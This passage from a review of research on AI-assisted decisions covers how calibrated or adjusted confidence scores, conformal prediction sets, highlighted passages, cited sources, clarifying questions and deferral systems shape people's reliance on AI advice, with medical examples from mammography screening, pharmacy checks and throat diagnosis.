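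One defence of adjusted scores is that they may convey the real probability better than the unadjusted ones do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) adjusted calibrated scores using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people distort probabilities when making decisions. The adjustment brought people's decisions closer to the AI's predictions, which calibration alone did not do, and it didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI. However, closer agreement with an AI can include more agreement with its errors.

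The main objection is that an exaggerated score misleads the reader. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own experiments, and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. The harm is clearest when one error is more harmful than another. Suppose a doctor should treat any patient with more than a 10% chance of disease. If the AI is 88% sure that a patient is healthy, the chance of disease is 12%, and the doctor should treat. With α = 1 and β = 1, the AI would display 95%, and the doctor would wrongly leave the patient untreated.

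Exaggerating the scores may also stop working once people get feedback, which participants in these experiments did not. The formula for exaggerating scores has the same form as the one Li and Steyvers used for learning, so a person whose baseline trust fell to −1 would exactly cancel a β of 1. People in the dots experiment made larger corrections within 50 rounds. People who found out about the exaggeration might also lose trust in the AI's answers, as happened with the city photos.

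Li and colleagues also warn that a company could adjust confidence scores for its own benefit. For instance, a financial adviser's AI could show more confidence in the products that earn the firm the most.

Displayed scores can also change how confident people are in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. Many became too sure of themselves and then accepted less of the AI's correct advice. For others, confidence moved closer to their real accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that an AI with inaccurate scores can bring people's confidence closer to their real accuracy.

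### Scores that take account of the user's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a different reason why calibrated scores can fail, even for people who read them perfectly. Calibration is an average over all cases, so among the cases where a particular user feels doubtful, a higher score might go with a lower chance that the AI is right.

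Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 40% chance of having an infection and another 100 a 60% chance. Before seeing the score, the doctor either doubts that the patient is infected or is fairly sure of it. This table uses invented numbers to show how many patients in each group have the infection.

| | AI score 40% | AI score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 28 of 40 (70%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Doctor fairly sure | 12 of 60 (20%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
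| All patients | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the patients the doctor feels fairly sure about are infected slightly more often than the rest. If both errors are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the 70% and 83% groups, which gives the right decision for 156 of the 200 patients. But that policy means treating patients when both the AI and the doctor are doubtful, while leaving others untreated when the AI is more confident, which no sensible doctor would do. A doctor who takes higher confidence as a stronger reason to treat can get at most 140 right, by treating only when both are confident.

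Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores *human-aligned* if the outcome never becomes less likely when the AI's score and the person's confidence each rise or stay the same. The AI does not have to be as confident as the person. They prove that when scores are perfectly aligned, at least one optimal policy treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act.

One way to align the scores is to calibrate them separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, a doubtful doctor would see 70% where the original score was 40%, and 25% where it was 60%. A doctor who was fairly sure would see 20% where the original score was 40%, and 83% where it was 60%. Treating every patient above 50% would then give the right decision for 156 patients. Unlike exaggerated scores, these match the actual infection rates, so 70% of the patients with a score of 70% have the infection. But the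 system has to measure the doctor's confidence before it displays a score.

The first evidence came from existing data on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues had used. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities, where the scores were also the best aligned. The tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution about the conclusion.

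*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with players' own by changing which cards players saw. When players' first guess was not the best one, the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group.

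That comparison is hard to interpret because the groups saw different selections of cards. A fourth group allows a cleaner test because its players saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with realigned scores. They ended with the best guess only about 2 points more often than that group, whether or not their first guess was the best one. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess was already the best and weak when it wasn't. The benefit of realigned scores looks small so far, but the realignment removed only part of the misalignment, so a better method might achieve more.

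Alignment might also make it easier to learn how to use scores. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much a learner loses, relative to the best policy, while learning when to follow the AI. With four levels of personal confidence and ten possible AI scores, a learner who assumes nothing has to learn what to do in 40 combinations. With aligned scores, the learner needs only four cutoffs, one for each level of personal confidence. In general, the worst-case loss over *T* decisions grows at least as fast as √(*H* × *B* × *T*), where *H* and *B* are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, a learner can keep this loss to about √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), which does not depend on the number of AI scores.

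The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. The algorithms learned with smaller losses when they assumed that a higher score was always a stronger reason to act, except in income guessing, where the scores often broke that rule. These were simulations, so they don't show that people would learn faster. The analysis also assumes that the learner always finds out what the right decision would have been, whereas a bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

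## Partial answers: option sets, marked passages and reasons for doubt

A confidence score shows how doubtful an answer is, but not which part is doubtful or what the right answer might be. In several experiments above, people could tell that an answer might be wrong but had nothing better to replace it with. Developers can try to help by listing alternatives, marking the weak part of an answer, or giving people something they can check.

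### How to build a prediction set

The simplest list of options always contains the model's three most likely answers. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, varies the length of the lists so that they contain the right answer at a rate the developer chooses in advance. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer takes past cases with known answers and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability.

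Suppose the model gave the right diagnoses for nine past skin patches probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 75%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 20% and 10%. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90. If the list should contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time, the cutoff is the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, counting from the lowest, which is 0.80. (If the position isn't a whole number, the developer rounds it up.) The list for a new patch includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.80 or lower, which means a probability of at least 20%.

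Suppose the model gives the patch on the forearm a 60% probability of ringworm, 25% of discoid eczema and 12% of psoriasis. Its list is "ringworm or discoid eczema". If another patch has a 92% probability of ringworm, its list contains only ringworm. For a rate of 90%, the cutoff would be the ninth score, 0.90, and the forearm list would also include psoriasis.

The method works because the score of a new patch that resembles the old ones is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the list includes the right diagnosis 80% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the lists will be longer if the model is poor.

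The guarantee is an average over all patches. If two-thirds of patches are easy, the list could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the easy ones and only 50% of the hard ones, and still meet the 80% target. The guarantee also depends on new cases being like those used for calibration, so a system calibrated on adults might miss the target for babies.

Deciding what to do with the list is also difficult. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that a list may show more clearly than a single answer that several options fit the evidence, but calls its best use "underdefined". A list leaves out the probabilities, which people need when one error is more harmful than another, and it can leave out an option that matters. If the diagnosis at 12% were a dangerous infection that doctors should treat whenever its probability exceeds 10%, the shorter list would still omit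 it.

### When lists help people choose

Cresswell and colleagues tested lists on 450 people. Participants chose from 10 or 20 labels to identify the object in a photo shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name referred to. One group had no help, another saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw a conformal list. Both kinds of list contained the right label at about the same rate, which participants knew. Everyone saw the right answer after each choice.

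On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with the fixed three-label lists, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. The conformal lists were shorter on average (1.7 to 2.5 labels). They helped most when they contained a single label, so much of the benefit came from cases where the list amounted to one confident answer.

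However, no group saw the model's best answer on its own. On the emotion task, that answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people using the lists would have scored about eight points higher by always following it. The model alone was also more accurate than every group on the names task, but less accurate than every group on the photos. The trial shows that lists of varying length are better than lists of fixed length, but it did not test whether they are better than a single answer.

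Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) did include a single answer in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 participants labelled photos with no help, with the model's top answer and its probability, with its top ten answers and their probabilities, or with a conformal list. Some of the photos had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made the model much less accurate.

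On ordinary photos, people were less accurate with conformal lists than with the top answer or the top ten. On corrupted photos, where the top answer was often wrong and its probability misleading, the lists gave some advantage, especially when short. People did not seem to value this advantage. At the end, they were willing to pay about the same for each display, and if anything less for the lists.

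Some lists were too long to narrow the choice much. Even on ordinary photos, about 5% of lists contained more than 60 labels. In the follow-up on the emotion task, when the average list was longer (2.77 labels instead of 2.49), accuracy was lower (56.9% instead of 59.1%), mainly because fewer lists contained a single label. Cresswell and colleagues, who ran the follow-up, did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. Long lists also tend to appear on cases that people find hard without help, so their length explains only part of the lower accuracy on them.

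### Whether people should have to choose from the list

A system can also forbid answers that aren't on the list. If the list contains the right answer 90% of the time, the restriction guarantees an error in the other 10% of cases, but it stops people from choosing an answer outside the list when the right one is on it.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, compared the two designs in a large image-labelling study. The strict version required people to choose from the list, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and then pick any label. People did better with the strict version. They also did better with shorter lists, except on very easy images.

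*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the same study to justify restricting people to the list. When people were free to choose any answer, they consistently had fewer cases of finding the right answer when the list lacked it than of answering wrongly when the list contained it. Some of these errors may have been wrong labels picked from the list, which a restriction wouldn't prevent. But people did better overall under the restriction, which suggests that, when free to choose, they too often went outside lists that contained the right answer.

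This depends on the lists containing the right answer as often as promised. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people who were free to ignore the conformal lists chose from them 92% to 99% of the time, almost exactly as often as the lists contained the right answer. Requiring them to choose from the lists would have changed few of their choices, and it would be dangerous if the lists began to omit the right answer more often on unfamiliar cases.

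People can also find a longer list more helpful without becoming more accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller in which people trusted conformal lists more than single answers and found them more useful. The experiment had 15 people per group, which was too few to show a difference in accuracy.

### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

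Lists suit questions with a fixed set of possible answers. But a chatbot's reply usually mixes several claims, some much more likely to be right than others, so marking the doubtful ones might help people decide what to check.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 US adults, 48 in each of four groups. Nearly all had a degree, all had used language models, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they saw a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web before deciding.

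As described earlier, people saw the same answers with no marks, a score for the whole answer, a diagram of the reasoning or shaded words. To get the score, the researchers asked the model how sure it was. For the diagram, the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, then rated each one. For the shading, the researchers used the probability the model had given to each word, with darker red for less probable words.

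| | No marks | Score for whole answer | Diagram of reasoning | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers that were right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Only the shaded words significantly changed agreement, raising it by about six percentage points on both right and wrong answers. That pattern is consistent with a general increase in acceptance, though in a second set of estimates in the same paper, the rise on wrong answers is 11 points. None of the marks significantly changed accuracy or how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

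One possible reason is that a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "usually" and "often" in a correct sentence, then give a high probability to a wrong dose. If most of an answer is unshaded, people may be more likely to trust the errors in the unshaded text. Some participants used the red words to decide where to look, but others found them distracting and called them "visual noise".

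The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw the diagram clicked fewer links than people who saw no marks (0.32 per question versus 0.56) and made fewer web searches (0.25 versus 0.34). Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat the diagram as a substitute for checking.

People who saw marks did, however, search more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%), whereas people without marks showed no significant difference. Most of the searches that people with marks skipped may therefore have been unnecessary. But they accepted wrong answers just as often as people without marks.

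The whole-answer score and the diagram both made people significantly less confident in their own answers, but the accuracy of those answers stayed the same.

### Highlighting in code and search answers

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2025), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested two ways of highlighting AI-written code with 30 programmers. The programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights showed which parts they would probably need to edit. Highlighting the parts to which the model gave the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing.

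Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied people who used AI search to compare products. Coloured highlights on possibly wrong information helped them spot errors and make more accurate decisions. In both this task and the programming one, people had a clear way to act on a highlight, since a programmer could rewrite the line and a shopper could look up the figure. Participants answering the medical questions had links and a search panel, but they often couldn't settle the question even after checking.

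### Choosing what to check in a long answer

A long answer may contain too many doubtful passages to check them all. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that ranks them. It marks words, sentences, longer passages and pairs of statements that seem to conflict. Clicking a mark opens a card that describes what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for example with a web search or a follow-up question.

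Eighteen people each reviewed two long AI answers, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They could make up to five checks on each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
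| Correct judgments about the checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. Participants also found the task less demanding with U-Lens. It clearly helped them find errors to check, but the study was too small to show whether it helped them decide correctly once they had looked.

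The advantage could come partly from the ranking alone. Both displays used the same confidence signal for sentences, but the simpler one reduced it to three labels, so many sentences often looked equally doubtful. A plain list of sentences sorted by confidence might have prevented many of the wasted checks, but the researchers did not test one or include a group that saw no marks.

Six participants worried that following the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said they would never have checked a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. The study counted wasted checks but not the errors people missed in unmarked text, so it can't show how much harm this did. People deferred less to the suggested method of checking, using the main recommendation for only 43 of their 90 checks.

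### Explaining why the answer is doubtful

A chatbot could also explain its doubt, for instance by saying that two studies of a treatment reached opposite conclusions, so the reader knows what to look up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a method for writing such explanations in fact-checking, where evidence often conflicts. Human raters found these explanations more helpful than ones the model wrote without the method. But helpfulness ratings don't show whether readers would reject more false claims.

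The thesis also warns that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. For example, a chatbot might give conflicting studies as its reason for doubt when it has confused two drugs. A reader might then compare the studies instead of checking whether the answer describes the right drug.

Giving a reason can still change how people feel, as it did for some of the abstentions in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, but the experiment did not test whether it improved decisions.

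### Sources and visible contradictions

The evidence on sources is better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. The AI's answer was right half the time and came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

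| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. People with sources still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

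Which format leads to the most correct answers depends on how often the AI is right. When the AI was right half the time, people answered about 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 52% with sources and an explanation. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69% and 74%. By these estimates, adding the explanation would help once the AI is right on more than about 57% of questions.

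Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they had not. Those who clicked may already have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which Kim and colleagues stress is not always true of AI citations. Irrelevant or invented sources might make a wrong answer more convincing.

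A hedge might encourage people to check an answer's source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which people checked the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. The pilot had six participants, which is enough only to justify a larger experiment.

Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. In one, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one, a statistically significant difference.

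These contradictions occurred naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed in other ways, such as being easier to reason about. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but they did not test it. The idea seems promising because a reader can confirm a contradiction without outside knowledge.

### Clarifying questions

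Sometimes an answer is doubtful because the person has left out a detail. A chatbot that can't tell ringworm from eczema could ask whether the patch has a clear centre, which might make its next answer more accurate. The question could also affect how carefully the person reads that answer.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) studied this effect with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant to make three everyday plans, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For instance, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

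People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% among those who had not. They also accepted more of the sound plans (76% compared with 61%), so the questions seem to have raised acceptance in general. They spent less time reviewing the plans (55 seconds compared with 81) and felt less need to double-check them. They felt better understood and were more satisfied, but their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

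Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the plans now matched people's preferences and needed fewer changes. But people also accepted flawed plans more often when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%). Answering a question about installation may have made people feel that the assistant had dealt with installation, including the deadline. Zheng and colleagues can't separate this from the effect of people seeing their own preference in that part of the plan.

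These questions were about what people wanted, and the assistant never said it was unsure. A question that reveals doubt, such as "I can't tell these two conditions apart without knowing whether the patch has a clear centre", might make people more careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

The study does suggest that vague suspicion rarely stops people from accepting an error. At the end, the researchers pointed out each error and asked whether people had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the specific problem had accepted the faulty part of the plan 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). People gave these reports after learning about the errors, so some may have misremembered, but the gap is very large.

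## Medicine and other high-stakes work

In most of the experiments so far, people lost little by accepting a wrong answer, and some found out within seconds whether they had been right. The stakes are higher for a radiologist reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray), because a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm sends a healthy woman for more tests. It can also take years to learn which mammograms were really clear, so radiologists have a much harder time learning from experience what an AI's confidence scores mean. But clinicians have a good alternative to the AI's answer, which many lay participants lacked.

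Diagnostic software often gives clinicians no sign of when to use it. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complains in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), an interview study. One remedy is to add a second program that selects the cases the AI should handle and passes the rest to a clinician.

### How CoDoC chooses which cases to hand over

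*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes such a program, CoDoC, which Google and DeepMind developed. It learns from three facts about each past case: the diagnostic AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's verdict, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It doesn't use the image, so a hospital can add CoDoC to an AI product that the hospital can't modify.

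For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician does better. Suppose the AI says "no cancer" whenever its score is near 0.3. Handing those cases to a clinician helps when the clinician recalls a woman who has cancer, and does harm when the clinician recalls a healthy one. If λ is the weight on finding cancers and 1 − λ the weight on avoiding false alarms, the benefit of handing over is

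λ × *a* − (1 − λ) × *b*,

where *a* is the share of all women with cancer who have this score and whom the clinician recalls, and *b* is the same share among healthy women. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 2%, equal weights give a benefit of 1.5 points, so CoDoC hands the cases over. If λ is only 0.2, the benefit is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the AI decides alone. At scores where the AI says "cancer", the benefit comes from healthy women whom the clinician clears, and the harm from women with cancer whom the clinician clears. The typical result is a middle band of scores that go to the clinician, with the AI deciding the cases at either end.

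This differs from a plain confidence cutoff, because an AI can be unsure about a case and still be more reliable than the clinician. But the cutoffs are hard to estimate. The UK breast screening data used to set them covered 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so many different cutoffs can look equally good. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, so it settles on one band that is more likely to work on new patients.

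The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 UK women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a further opinion where needed. If CoDoC had passed its doubtful cases to that process, it would have cut radiologists' reading by about two-thirds and found slightly more cancers. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) report 25% fewer false positives in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, although the reduction calculated from the rounded rates in the 2022 version is about 20%.

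For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement. Deferral works only if the clinician and the AI make different mistakes and the score helps indicate which of them is more likely to be right.

All of these results come from simulations on past cases. Clinicians may decide differently when they know that the AI has deferred to them, as they did in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. Seeing only the difficult mammograms might also change how radiologists read them.

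### Breast screening in simulation and in practice

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom simulated a similar system, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Their AI estimates the probability of cancer for each mammogram and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Two radiologists read the rest. The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the cutoffs and the other half to test them.

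The AI's result was certain for 38% of examinations, and it separated cancers from healthy breasts much better on those (an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 on the rest). Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would gain less from automation. Of the women recalled, 19% would have been recalled without a radiologist looking at their mammogram, which many women say they would not want.

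Germany has used a more cautious version in real screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. According to Inside Precision Medicine, the software tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" before the radiologist reads them. For the most suspicious, it shows an alert only if the radiologist calls the examination clear. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. Examinations in between get neither a tag nor an alert. Radiologists still read every examination, but they spent 43% less time on those tagged normal, according to *PRAIM*, a summary by Vara, the company that makes the software.

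Two other studies tested triage on women as they came for screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, summarised in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to one radiologist with AI support instead of the usual two. In a trial with 31,301 women, no radiologist read the examinations that the AI rated low-risk. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the trial's design and workload figures, and Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives its detection and recall results.

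| | Evidence | Cancers found, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without | Radiologists' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC, UK | Simulation | 68.3% and 67.6% of cancers | 15% fewer | 66% less |
| Dutch hybrid | Simulation | 6.6 and 6.7 per 1,000 women | 23.6 and 23.9 per 1,000 | 38% less |
| PRAIM, Germany | Real use, not randomised | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 | 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000 | 43% less time on examinations tagged normal |
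| MASAI, Sweden | Real use, randomised | 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 | False positives 1.5% in both groups | 44% less |
| Low-risk examinations unread | Prospective, same women under both methods | 15% more | Nearly 15% more | 64% less |

The results from real use are at least as good as those from the simulations. PRAIM is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because radiologists chose when to use the AI and may have chosen differently for different women, a problem MASAI does not have. In the last trial, women recalled under the AI method were about as likely to have cancer as those recalled by standard reading. Recalling more women usually lowers that likelihood, so the method probably did more than make radiologists more willing to recall women.

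These studies test the AI and the workflow together, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from handing over the right cases. But they do suggest that triage has a practical advantage over confidence displays, because the system applies the cutoff itself and radiologists don't have to work out what "70%" means.

The cutoff still has to suit the clinic where the AI is used. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past UK examinations, where it found more cancers than the first radiologist had. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found that the cutoff needed resetting because the new cases differed from the old ones. An AI that decides some cases alone could make many errors before anyone noticed such a change.

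### Pharmacists and a display of uncertainty

When clinicians make every decision themselves, an uncertainty display can affect the outcome only by influencing their judgment. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested one with 30 US pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared 200 photos of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. They had AI help with half of the photos, in the form of ticks and crosses for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. For 15 of the pharmacists, the AI also showed a histogram of 50 probability estimates, which had a narrow green peak when the AI's confidence was high and was flat and multicoloured when it was low.

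The AI is normally right more than 98% of the time, but the researchers chose cases so that its advice was right on only 79%.

| Correct decisions | No AI | Ticks and crosses | With histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
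| All cases | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to accept a wrong pill. However, each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so 83.3% is 25 of 30 decisions and 76.7% is 23 of 30. A difference of two decisions is too small to support that conclusion. The histogram's advantage in the first row is more convincing because it comes from 330 decisions per group.

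The histogram also made pharmacists reject more of the right pills that the AI had correctly approved (5.9%, compared with 0.8%). This matters more in a real pharmacy, where wrong pills are much rarer than the 24% in the experiment. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 bottles contain the wrong pill, the AI is right 98.5% of the time, and pharmacists respond as they did here. With ticks and crosses alone, they would miss about 1.3 wrong pills and reject about 10 right ones. With the histogram, they would miss about 0.6 and reject about 59. They would make roughly 75 more needless checks for each extra wrong pill they caught. That could still be worthwhile, since a second look takes seconds and a wrong drug can kill, but a display that lowers overall accuracy is an improvement only if missing a wrong pill is that much worse than rejecting a right one.

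Pharmacists who saw the histogram were also faster in all four situations. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a pill, for example, they took 7.6 seconds, compared with 9.3 for the other group. But they were on average seven years younger, which may explain some of the difference. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed eye movements from the same trial and found that the histogram made pharmacists look at the original images for longer. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though the eye-movement analysis left out some trials with extreme readings and measured looking time rather than time to a decision.

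### Doctors who saw how often the AI agreed with itself

In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a different signal with 32 throat specialists and trainees in China. The clinicians listened to hoarse patients' voices and chose one of seven categories, such as a benign growth or a possible cancer. One to two weeks later, they saw the same cases again with an AI's assessment. The AI had typically judged each patient seven times, using different combinations of recordings, and the display showed how many of those judgements favoured each category.

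Clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% over 800 assessments. It rose by 14.7 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. Clinicians who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 39% of cases where it was right and 30% of cases where it was wrong, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The AI alone was right on 71% of the patients, so the clinicians would have done better by always following it.

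The AI's assessment helped clinicians about as much when its readings agreed closely as when they didn't, which suggests that clinicians made little use of the agreement figure. They may have been right to be wary of it, because overlapping recordings can easily produce the same mistake several times. The trial had no group that saw the AI's answer without the agreement figure, so it can't show whether the figure helped. No clinicians reviewed their cases a second time without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking another look.

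The same readings could also be used to catch more precancerous or cancerous growths. When the researchers took the category that most readings gave, the AI identified 74% of these growths. When they raised an alert if at least two of seven readings pointed to such a growth, it identified 86%, but there were more false alarms, and about half of the alerts were for patients without one. They built this lower cutoff into the system because they considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm. Clinicians never saw the alert, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

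A small study of spinal MRI scans, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), reports that nine physicians trusted an AI's outlines of diseased tissue more when they could see its uncertainty (3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2). They also reviewed each scan faster, in 39 seconds instead of 45. These changes are welcome only if physicians still notice bad outlines, which neither trust ratings nor review times measure.

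Comparable trials with judges, loan officers or benefits staff seem scarce. The experiments on rearrest predictions and personal finance described earlier did not test professionals making decisions in their own jobs, so it is unclear how far results from clinics apply to courts or banks.

### General warnings about AI

Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their health usually see only a fixed notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared that notice with a much fuller warning in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. The control group of 116 people saw the notice at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either the risks of language models in general or risks specific to health, and about half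 of them also read about how the models work. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on topics from diabetes to loneliness.

The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how the models work had no significant further effect. People who had read the cards were also less inclined to favour AI over ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but they still preferred AI for companionship.

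But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the notice, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who already knew more about language models seemed to gain confidence. In their comments, many people said they would be careful or verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

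Some people in the control group may have been too confident in their decisions. The study did not measure whether anyone relied on the answers appropriately, since participants never had to accept or reject one. Every group saw the standard notice or something stronger, so the experiment also can't show whether the notice has any effect by itself.

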